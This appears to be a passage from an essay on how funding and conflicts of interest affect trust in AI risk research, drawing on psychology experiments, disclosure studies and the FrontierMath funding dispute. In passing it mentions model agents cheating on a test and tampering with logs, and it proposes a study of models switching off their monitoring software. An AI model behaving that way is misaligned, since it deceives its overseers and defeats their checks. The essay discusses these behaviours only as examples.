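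In the model, the company misleads the field by funding scientists whose methods favour the worse treatment. A donor who is right about AI would bring researchers to the truth sooner by funding those whose methods favour the correct view. But readers cannot tell from the number of alarming or reassuring papers whether their funders were right.

None of the odds ratios above comes from research on AI, so any discount for AI is a guess by analogy. To measure a funding effect, researchers would have to collect many studies of the same question, have people who don't know the funders record the conclusions, and compare those conclusions by funder. Enough unfunded studies could be hard to find, because a few donors support many of the independent groups and the laboratories produce much of the other work. A more practical test would compare what foundation-funded researchers and laboratory employees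 conclude about the same model.

Until someone does this, the medical evidence is the best guide to which AI research needs the larger discount. A test whose method was published in advance, and which outsiders can repeat on a model anyone can download, most resembles a randomised trial. A literature review that concludes that AI is or is not an urgent danger is more like the reviews of passive smoking, where knowing who had paid the authors was nearly enough to predict their conclusions.

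## Whether the findings apply to donors and to companies that warn about their own products

Most experiments on funding and trust involve a company that funds favorable research on its own product, such as a drug company testing its own drug. Two of the main funders of AI risk research don't fit that pattern. Coefficient Giving has no product to sell, though it may want other things from its grants. Anthropic does sell a product, but when its chief executive says that AI could be catastrophic, he is telling customers something unfavorable about it.

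The 15 to 20 per cent loss of trust found in the food experiments may not carry over to donors or to companies that warn about their own products. Anthropic might even gain trust from its warnings, because people tend to believe speakers who speak against their own interests.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed in 1966 that people can be more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. They presented arguments about law enforcement as coming from either a criminal or a prosecutor. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, the criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement and much less so when he argued for leniency. Tougher courts would be bad for him, so readers could not attribute his argument for them to self-interest.

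Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at the reasons in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their experiment. Participants read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers presented the issue so that participants started out neutral. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

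Some participants learned that the lawyer's past tied him to either industrial or environmental interests. Others learned that his audience was either company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. The speech persuaded people more when it went against his past or his audience than when it fitted them.

When the lawyer had an environmental background, participants thought that he was sincere but that his background had distorted his view of the facts. The researchers called this a knowledge bias. When he was speaking to environmentalists, participants thought he was telling them what they wanted to hear, which the researchers called a reporting bias.

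Wood explains both results by how listeners account for a speaker's position. They may attribute it to his background, to pressure from his audience, or to the facts. If his background or audience is enough to explain it, they give the facts less credit. If both would have led him to the opposite position, they conclude that the facts must be strong.

Complaints about AI research fall into the same two groups. Someone who says that a worried donor funds worried researchers alleges a knowledge bias, and someone who says that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to influence legislators alleges a reporting bias. Proof that Dario Amodei means what he says would rebut only the second complaint. A suspected knowledge bias can make a speaker less persuasive even when people think he is sincere, as happened with the lawyer with the environmental past.

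There are several reasons to doubt that Anthropic would benefit as much as the criminal did. Wood lists nine studies in which speakers who defied expectations generally did better, but notes that other experiments did not always find the effect. Few researchers had checked what the audience expected. Koeske and Crano's 1968 experiment also included a speaker about whom the audience had no expectations. A speaker who said what the audience expected was slightly less credible than him but just as persuasive.

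Readers of AI research also seldom start out neutral. Wood expected the advantage to disappear when a speaker's position was too far from the listener's own for the listener to accept. Such a listener would not see the facts as a plausible reason for the position and would look for another motive. A person who thinks human extinction is a fantasy may react this way to Amodei, even if his warnings seem to go against his own interests.

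The survey by Barrios and colleagues is another reason for doubt, because the public lost trust in the ride-sharing and income tax studies even when the findings went against the company or the author's own book. Neither example is quite the same as a company warning about its own product, but they suggest that ordinary readers sometimes notice only that somebody has an interest, without considering whether the findings favor it.

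If a warning gains credibility, readers may examine it less carefully. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) argue that people who trust a source because it defied their expectations see little need to scrutinise its message. A journalist who would closely question a laboratory's claim that its model is safe might repeat its claim that the model is dangerous without asking how anyone tested it.

### Confession, advertisement or bid for regulation

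Everybody knew what the criminal stood to lose from tougher courts, but people disagree about what a laboratory stands to lose by warning about AI. They therefore disagree about whether its warnings are claims against interest.

A company's warning about its own product can be read as a confession. Psychologists have studied confessions as "stealing thunder", which means revealing something damaging about yourself before anyone else can. *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* (Kotowski, 2004) reviews experiments on this, set mostly in courtrooms and politics. People in these experiments were most persuasive when the damaging fact never came out, less persuasive when they admitted it, and least persuasive when somebody else revealed it. In one unpublished study, a candidate who admitted to a scandal got almost as much support from voters as if there had been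 no scandal.

Admitting something damaging can occasionally be more persuasive than not mentioning it. Kotowski describes an experiment on asking for a date, in which the person asking had recently been diagnosed with a curable sexually transmitted disease. Of the people asked, 70 per cent agreed if the person admitted the diagnosis, 60 per cent if nobody mentioned it, and 50 per cent if someone else revealed it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the studies measured persuasion in different ways. Kotowski's own experiment also did not support his hypotheses about how admission produces the benefit.

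A company that expects to be exposed therefore has a selfish reason to confess. OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack when it could no longer stay silent, so the account is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would volunteer a danger that no outsider knew about. Forecasts such as Amodei's are even less like confessions, because they do not admit to any harm already done.

Cynics often treat a company's warnings about its own products as advertising. They reason, as Scott Alexander puts it on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to handle a company's workflow. Kotowski retells a story from the psychologist Robert Cialdini about a waiter who would tell customers that the dish they had ordered was not very good that evening and recommend a slightly cheaper one. He seemed to be giving up part of his tip for their sake, so they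 trusted his advice, ordered more and gave him bigger tips than his colleagues got. A laboratory could gain in the same way if its warnings convinced customers that it was more honest than its competitors.

This explanation fits some warnings much better than others. A laboratory that says its model can break into well-defended computers is advertising the model's skill as well as warning of a danger. A report that a model's agents cheated on a test and tried to tamper with the logs is poor advertising, because businesses want software that follows instructions.

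Other critics see the warnings as a bid for regulation. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the AI safety movement, accuses Amodei and his allies of seeking regulatory capture to create an AI "cartel". It adds that the outside evaluators would come from the same circle as the companies' safety staff, and reports that Vice President JD Vance called the campaign a possible "Trojan horse" for protecting established companies.

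The newsletter does not apply this test to its own side. It praises Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, for calling the fears "made up". Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and a slowdown could cost it a lot of business. By the reasoning of the 1978 experiment, Huang's denial should not gain credibility from who he is, because people would expect it from someone in his position.

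Alexander's history of Amodei's opinions is also relevant to the accusation of a cartel. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who presented ideas to OpenAI's executives for avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, including a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

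Amodei's 2026 proposal resembles one he supported four years before he founded Anthropic, so the idea can't have begun as a plan to protect that company. But he already worked at OpenAI, a leading laboratory that a coalition might also have protected. Brockman's reported reaction is stronger evidence against that motive, because he cared mainly about beating competitors and apparently did not see the plan as a way to do it.

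### When a published warning deserves extra belief

Even if a warning hurts the company that publishes it, the company's admission doesn't show that the warning is true without a further assumption about the warnings the company keeps to itself.

Goldman's method of measuring testimony shows what is missing. The strength of a published warning is

P(test warns | danger) / P(test warns | no danger) × P(company publishes | warning is true) / P(company publishes | warning is false).

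The first fraction depends on the quality of the test, and the second depends on the company's choices. If the company suppresses true and false warnings equally often, the second fraction is 1, and a published warning is just as strong evidence as the same warning from a publisher with no conflict of interest. It is stronger evidence only if the company suppresses false warnings more often than true ones.

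If 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, tests with the same power and error rate as before would produce 80 true warnings and 45 false ones. The table shows what readers would see under four publication policies.

| What the company publishes | True warnings | False warnings | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every warning | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| One in five of all warnings | 16 | 9 | 64% |
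| One in five true warnings and one in 20 false ones | 16 | About 2 | 88% |
| One in 20 true warnings and one in five false ones | 4 | 9 | 31% |

A company could follow the third policy without intending to. Its staff would prefer an alarming result to be wrong, so they may check it several times and catch more mistakes. Motivated reasoning, which makes a company's good news less reliable, would then make its bad news more reliable.

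The fourth policy is also possible. A solid finding about a model already on sale could delay a launch or lead to a lawsuit, so lawyers have a strong reason to block it. A flimsy finding about a future model does little damage and may attract useful attention. A company that uses warnings as advertising or lobbying would also have less reason to check them. Outsiders can't tell which policy a company follows, but they can find out whether it describes its checks and whether anyone else has repeated the test.

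When a company suppresses warnings, the harm comes mainly from making its silence a weaker sign of safety. If it published every warning, a danger it had not warned about would have only a 2 per cent chance of being real. If it published one warning in five, that chance would be 9 per cent. Readers could still trust the published warnings as much as before.

### Donors with nothing to sell

A reader who learns that a foundation paid for some research might liken the foundation to a company, an advocacy group or a political donor. These comparisons are the best available guide because the experiments on disclosed funding described so far do not isolate the effect of money from a philanthropist who already has a view on the question.

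The advocacy group in the food experiments slightly raised the public's trust, but an author's political donations lowered it by about 30 per cent when the finding suited the party that received them. Coefficient's name on a paper may therefore do no harm if readers see Coefficient as an advocacy group, but it could lower trust more than Kellogg's did if they see Coefficient as a political donor.

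People may have seen the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, as a check on the food industry. Someone who thinks AI companies have most of the power could see a foundation that funds warnings about AI the same way, while someone who thinks billionaires are buying influence in Washington would think the foundation itself needs checking.

Critics try to settle whether the findings apply to donors by how they describe them to readers. The Dossier introduces Dustin Moskovitz as a "Kamala Harris megadonor" and adds that he was an early investor in Anthropic. This presents his philanthropy as both a political tie and an industry tie, and leaves out the research he funds. A reader who knew him only as a donor who had asked Anthropic and its competitors to slow down would probably react differently.

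Having no product also protects a foundation less if its money comes from a company. In the British tobacco survey, people lost trust in a scientific foundation when they learned that tobacco money funded it. Readers may react the same way to a foundation that holds Anthropic shares, although Anthropic probably has a much better reputation among most readers than Philip Morris had in Britain.

The 1978 experiment suggests that people will suspect foundation-funded researchers of a knowledge bias more than a reporting bias. They may accept that the researchers believe what they write but assume that the donor chose them for believing it. On that view, reassuring findings should gain credibility. If Redwood reported that a widely feared behaviour rarely occurs, its funder's known concern about AI would make the report more persuasive. Whether the report deserved the extra credibility would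 again depend on whether Redwood checks reassuring results harder than alarming ones.

### Trust in the companies

People's existing opinion of AI companies will also affect how they take a warning. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. Support for regulating AI was broad, but support for slowing down AI development or banning advanced systems was lower among people who trusted AI companies more and higher among people who trusted the government more.

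A company that wants its warnings to lead to new laws faces a difficulty, because the people most likely to support those laws tend to trust it less, and those who trust it more may feel that it already has the danger under control. However, trusting a company to behave responsibly is different from believing what it says about risk, and only a survey that measured both could show how they are related.

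The survey took place long before the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slowdown, so it is a poor guide to how much people trust AI companies now. Bullock and colleagues also did not compare the companies with independent scientists, the comparison that matters most for judging AI risk research.

### A direct test

A single experiment could answer several of these questions by varying only who paid for a claim about AI risk. The design below is a proposal and does not describe existing research.

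Participants would read a short account of a test of whether an AI model tries to switch off its monitoring software. Half would read that it often tried (a warning) and half that it almost never did (a reassurance), with the same methods described in both cases. The account would name the funder as a frontier laboratory, a foundation concerned about AI risk, an industry political group or a government research agency, or would name no funder. Each person would read only one of the ten versions, so that nobody could compare funders and guess the study's purpose.

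Participants would then estimate the probability that the finding was true and say why they thought the funder had paid for the work. Those shown no funder would say who they thought had paid, since they may have assumed a conflict anyway. A questionnaire some weeks earlier would record how dangerous participants considered AI. The study could also borrow a step from Wood's experiment, in which 79 students predicted what a speaker would argue without reading what he said, to check that a claim really does defy expectations.

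The positions in the dispute make different predictions about how much readers should believe each finding, compared with the same text without a funder:

| Position | Laboratory's warning | Laboratory's reassurance | Foundation's warning | Foundation's reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires and AI companies pay for alarm | Less | No clear prediction | Less | More |
| AI companies pay for reassurance | More | Less | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
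| Readers should judge evidence apart from its funder | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The two charges conflict most directly over the laboratory's warning. Critics who think laboratories profit from fear should trust it less, while critics who think laboratories profit from calm should treat it as a claim against interest and distrust the industry group's reassurance. If the public simply distrusts companies, as the ride-sharing result suggests, it will trust both of the laboratory's messages less. None of these results would show which critics are right about how funding affects research, because the experiment measures only how readers react to the funding.

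The sample would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the researchers would need

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.2² ≈ 393

people for each version, or 3,930 altogether. A difference of 0.2 is less than half the effect that a scientist's conflict of interest had in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, so the study could detect a fairly mild reaction.

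Showing that naming the laboratory affects a warning differently from a reassurance would take more people, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own random error. This doubles the number needed, to about 785 for each version and 7,850 in total. Barrios and colleagues planned to recruit more than twice as many for their own follow-up.

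## What disclosure and safeguards for independence achieve

Journals that require authors to disclose their funding may hope to warn readers, reduce bias in the research, or help honest researchers win the trust they deserve. Disclosure can warn readers if authors comply and readers notice. Whether it reduces bias or undeserved distrust is much less clear, yet policymakers nearly always rely on it, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*.

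### Advisers who disclosed and exaggerated more

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire is an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers had 147 students guess the value of six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $30. Some students acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The others, the estimators, read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were more than $5 off.

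In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, up to $5.50 if it exceeded the true value by more than $5. One of these groups disclosed the conflict in large bold type just below the adviser's suggestion, and the other did not disclose it.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
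|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, which was not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt less guilty once estimators had been warned, or because they expected estimators to discount the advice and raised it to compensate.

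The harm to estimators is less certain than the effect on advisers. The fall in estimators' pay from $1.59 to $1.25 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The students also tended to undervalue the coins, so the inflated advice brought the average guess almost exactly to the jars' average value of $18.16, although individual guesses were further off. When Cain instead measured guesses against what the unconflicted advisers thought the jars were worth, disclosure cost estimators a statistically significant 47 cents a jar.

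A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which participants could judge better. Each adviser kept the same partner for four rounds and had to handwrite the disclosure. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when they kept it hidden and $255,000 when they disclosed it. Those without a conflict suggested about $204,000 either way.

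Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published more work on the problem in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and Sunita Sah repeated their main study in 2019. The advisers in her study also gave more biased advice when they disclosed the conflict. Like the original team, she found little or no sign that disclosure changed listeners' accuracy or how much they discounted the advice. She found that disclosure left listeners financially worse off only when she pooled her data with the original results.

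People correct too little partly because a number influences them even when they know they should distrust it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Readers may have the same difficulty ignoring a laboratory's or a campaigner's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

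### When advisers can be caught

In other experiments, disclosure made advice less biased. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three sets of these, in which listeners learned how good past advice had been, listeners could punish bad advisers, or advisers belonged to a profession that expected them to put clients first. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce or increase bias, depending on whether advisers thought the norm was to serve the client or themselves.

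Cain and Banker object that the advisers in these experiments often knew their advice was wrong. An adviser who says a jar holds $30, after the experimenter has told him it holds at most $20, is lying and risks exposure. But a doctor who consults for a drug company usually believes in the drugs she prescribes, and nobody can easily prove that the money influenced her. Cain is defending his own experiments here, but the difference matters.

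By that reasoning, disclosure should do more good for tests that outsiders can repeat than for forecasts. A competitor may soon expose a laboratory that reports a false score on a public test, but a researcher who discloses a grant and then overstates or understates the chance of human extinction is much less likely to be caught. This is a guess, because the experiments studied advice to individuals, not research papers.

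Disclosure may also make people feel obliged to follow advice they distrust, because rejecting it would seem like an accusation. Cain and Banker say this pressure weakens when people can decide in private. Newspaper readers can ignore a report without offending anyone, but the pressure could affect officials who meet a laboratory's staff every week.

Disclosure could still reduce bias indirectly, if people gave up ties they would be embarrassed to reveal. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises mixed evidence from American medicine. A disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drugs, including cheap generic versions. After the federal disclosure law of 2012, average payments from drug companies to prescribers barely changed, but the money went to fewer doctors, in larger sums. In states that published the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 got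 less and those who had accepted more than $100 got more.

### Whether readers believe the statements

Honest researchers gain from disclosure only if readers can tell them from the others. When Barrios and colleagues asked economists whether their profession generally discloses conflicts adequately, 2 per cent said yes and another 43 per cent said "mostly". Asked about their own disclosures, 78 per cent gave an unqualified yes. Either economists are too suspicious of each other or many of them judge their own disclosures too leniently. The undisclosed ties in social media research suggest that some suspicion is reasonable.

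If readers don't believe disclosures, independent researchers lose trust because of other people's conflicts. In the earlier example, where readers gave every paper about 85 points of trust, the independent author loses 15 points and the conflicted one gains 24. Declaring no conflict would fix this only if a false declaration carried a serious risk. Barrios and colleagues suspect that weak enforcement is the main problem, since journals seldom punish authors who fail to disclose a conflict.

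An accurate disclosure can lower or raise trust in an adviser in ways that have little to do with whether the advice is sound. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a study of how British health professionals declare their interests, describes experiments in which people trusted advisers less after learning of a conflict, even when the advice was good and the adviser's interests matched the client's. It also describes an American trial that sent patients letters about their doctors' conflicts. Trust did not change overall, but about a fifth of the patients who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more.

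### Funding through an intermediary

Readers can miss a funding tie when the money passes through another organisation. In 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, pledging $1 billion over 12 years. *The UK public’s trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* tested how routing money through the foundation affected trust. Some people read about the company's science and others about the foundation's, in text taken from each organisation's website that did not say who funded the foundation. A third group read about Cancer Research UK.

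The charity's average trust score was 5.79, the foundation's was 5.04 and the company's was 4.66. The foundation scored higher than its funder but lower than the independent charity, even among people who had not learned about the tobacco money. It may have scored higher than the company partly because of its name, since a foundation for a smoke-free world sounds more benevolent than a cigarette maker.

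The researchers then revealed the funding and asked the same people again. Trust in the honesty of the foundation's scientists and in their findings fell, but trust in their competence did not. The participants therefore separated doubts about motive from doubts about skill, and this study is better evidence on that question than the Kellogg's experiment. The falls were modest. Judging from the published test statistics, the average change was about a quarter of the spread in individual changes. Answering the same questions twice must also have made the survey's purpose obvious.

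*Manufacturing doubt* reports five trials of messages from organisations sponsored by the alcohol, tobacco, fossil fuel and sugary drinks industries. These messages suggested other causes for the products' harms. The 3,284 people who read them were more often uncertain about the risk, or wrongly certain about it, than the 3,297 who read messages from independent organisations. The effect was larger among people who said they knew little about the subject.

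The two groups read different texts, so the trials mainly show that the industry-backed messages worked. They cannot show how much plainly stating who paid would have reduced the effect. They do show the risk when readers never learn about the sponsor, particularly readers who know too little to notice what the message leaves out.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In AI, FrontierMath had a hidden funder. It is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to measure what AI models can do. People who forecast catastrophic risk pay attention to results like these, although FrontierMath does not measure that risk. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that companies could not train their models on them.

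In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark on which earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch to keep this secret until the day of the announcement, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a claim that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems still did not know about the funding after the announcement.

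In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions, owned them, and could see both the questions and the solutions for all but 50. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and later a co-author of Mechanize's essay on "unfalsifiable stories of doom", replied to critics in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who funded the work or that OpenAI had access to the data. "We made a mistake in not being more transparent", he wrote, adding that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

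The 50 questions that OpenAI could not fully see were supposed to allow an independent check. But *bruce's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a statement by Epoch's lead mathematician that this set did not exist yet. So when o3's score came out, readers had not been told who the funder was, and the safeguard against the funder's influence was not in place.

OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The denial is plausible because work on the problems had started only around September 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 in December. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI cheated, but the secrecy still did harm. Readers thought OpenAI had been scored on somebody else's test when it owned the test, and mathematicians who might have refused to work for OpenAI had no chance to refuse.

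Critics of AI hype can use this case to argue that OpenAI bought a test it could look impressive on, and critics of AI warnings can use it to argue that the impressive score fed the alarm. Epoch has since relied much more on philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $70,000 from Coefficient in March 2025, two months after the dispute, for improvements to FrontierMath.

### Anonymous political donors on both sides

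In American politics, donors on both sides of the AI debate can legally stay anonymous. Build American AI, which paid the influencers, is a type of nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue, is the same type of nonprofit.

Public First Action has moved at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors into three super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic, the group's only publicly known donor, gave $20 million on the condition that none of it would influence federal elections, so Transformer concludes that the $5.5 million came from others. Even if so, Anthropic's gift may have helped indirectly by covering other costs, freeing more of the other donors' money for elections. Public First Action declined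 to comment on its donors.

The industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, discloses all its donors, so it is more open about election spending than its opponents. However, according to Transformer, its affiliate Build American AI almost certainly has undisclosed donors. Disclosed names can also mislead. Perplexity, an AI company barred from spending money on elections because it is a government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate entity.

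Donors who give openly make themselves easier to attack. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 directly to the safety super PACs, and his name is public. He said he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Anyone who dislikes his research can now point to the gift, and the survey by Barrios and colleagues suggests that this would lower readers' trust. A researcher who gave the same sum to Public First Action would avoid this because their name would stay hidden. If disclosure rules cover only one of these routes, they penalise people who give openly and encourage donors to use the other.

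### Refusing money and mixing funders

An evaluator can refuse laboratory money, as METR does. This removes the fear of losing a grant or contract, but not the fear of losing access to models. METR could pay for the tokens it now gets free, but it would then depend more on donors. Even a paying customer needs the laboratory's permission to study unreleased models or internal records. A laboratory could ease this problem by promising access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator published.

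Refusing money also means that some work will happen on a smaller scale or not at all. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before it agreed to work with OpenAI, and that evaluations as large as FrontierMath need substantial resources.

A ban on gifts also doesn't affect researchers who hope to work for a laboratory one day. Barrios and colleagues argue that such hopes do the most damage when there are few possible employers, because a researcher who annoys one has nowhere else to go. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, but they compete for staff, so a researcher who annoyed OpenAI might become more attractive to Anthropic.

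Taking money from several funders protects researchers only if they could afford to lose any one of them. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Epoch $451,000, about a fiftieth of what Coefficient gave it that month. Both funders worry about AI risk, so a second grant adds little protection against a bias they share. A foundation and a laboratory would have more different interests, but taking money from both would give hostile readers two ties to criticize. Each extra funder also takes up staff time with applications and reports.

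### Giving up control over results

A company that waives its right to review a paper can no longer suppress an unwelcome result. This makes economists trust the paper much more, but barely changes the public's trust. Barrios and colleagues want journals to reject papers that a data provider could review for any reason except confidentiality. They would also require authors to publish their data agreements, perhaps without the payment terms. That requirement would have revealed the secrecy clause in Epoch's contract before anyone relied on the benchmark.

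Companies that give up their veto can still choose what researchers see. Barrios and colleagues quote a leaked discussion at Uber about an academic who had finished a commissioned study and wanted data for an independent one. Some executives feared losing "editorial control". A senior colleague replied that the risk was low because Uber could work with him on framing the study and would decide which data he got.

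AI companies may share less with outside evaluators if they cannot check the results first. Some checks are legitimate, since an evaluator's report could reveal customers' data or explain how to attack a model. Anthropic's right to redact parts of METR's reports is a reasonable compromise if readers can see where the company removed something and why.

Medical researchers are starting to treat safeguards as part of disclosure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, asks authors to describe their conflicts of interest and any steps they took to stop those conflicts from influencing the trial. An AI evaluator could likewise state who chose the tests, who could block publication and what happens to its access to the model after an unfavourable report. But a guideline does not guarantee compliance. Disclosure across biomedical research is still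 often incomplete or inconsistent, according to *Transparency in Conflict of Interest Meta‐Research* (Faggion, 2026).

### Open data and preregistration

Preregistration means publishing a plan for a study before collecting the data, so that researchers cannot quietly change the question to fit the results. It seems to have made a large difference to medical trials. Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues (2018), in *Open and transparent research practices and public perceptions*, cite a comparison of large American trials before and after the National Institutes of Health began to require it in 2000. Before the requirement, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards.

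Landrum and colleagues take this as evidence that openness reduces the influence of conflicts of interest. The comparison better supports the claim that openness reduces false or exaggerated successes of every kind, because it does not single out researchers with conflicts. Other things may also have changed after 2000, such as the quality of existing treatments. Preregistration also does not prevent industrial selection, because researchers can honestly register the same methods that led a funder to choose them.

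Landrum and colleagues also tested whether openness wins the public's trust. They showed each of 1,097 Americans a press release from Monsanto, an invented company called Virens or an invented university department. Most of the releases were about a new genetically modified soybean. In some versions, the company or department said it now preregistered its studies, published its data and explained its methods. In others, it vaguely pledged to take responsibility for results.

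Openness made the organisation seem slightly more credible. A rough conversion of the published results puts the gain at about 4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 for being a university instead of a company. Openness did not help companies more than it helped the university, so it did not close the gap between them. A conflict of interest creates doubts about researchers' benevolence, but openness had no significant effect on how benevolent or competent people thought the researchers were.

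People's opinions of genetically modified food accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in the credibility ratings, while openness accounted for less than 1 per cent. If arguments about AI are similar, a laboratory that publishes all its data will still struggle to persuade people who already think it is lying. Many people may not realise that openness is unusual. Nearly half the participants believed that scientists usually have to publish their data, and only a fifth knew that they do not.

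Openness is more useful for making research reliable than for making it trusted. It also has particular drawbacks in AI. Publishing all of FrontierMath would have ruined Epoch's test by letting companies train on the answers. Evaluators who publish the details of a dangerous capability may help someone use it. Preregistration suits a test that a laboratory runs before every release, but METR and Redwood could hardly have registered a plan for investigating the Hugging Face attack, since they did not know what they would find.

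### Public money and second opinions

Government funding frees evaluators from dependence on laboratories and foundations, and it can come with legal powers that a charity lacks. But governments have interests too, as the research on central banks suggests. A ministry may resist an alarming report if it wants AI companies to invest in its country, or accept one too readily if it wants a larger budget for AI security. Public institutes also have trouble keeping staff, and their programmes may take money from laboratories, as The Alignment Project does.

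Another remedy is to assume that everyone has a conflict and let readers compare different accounts. In their 2011 experiments, Cain and colleagues found that people corrected better for biased advice when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. Few advisers on AI are unbiased, but some have opposed interests, such as OpenAI and Redwood, and readers could compare their separate accounts of the Hugging Face attack. However, a second account may depend on the company's cooperation, as Redwood's did.
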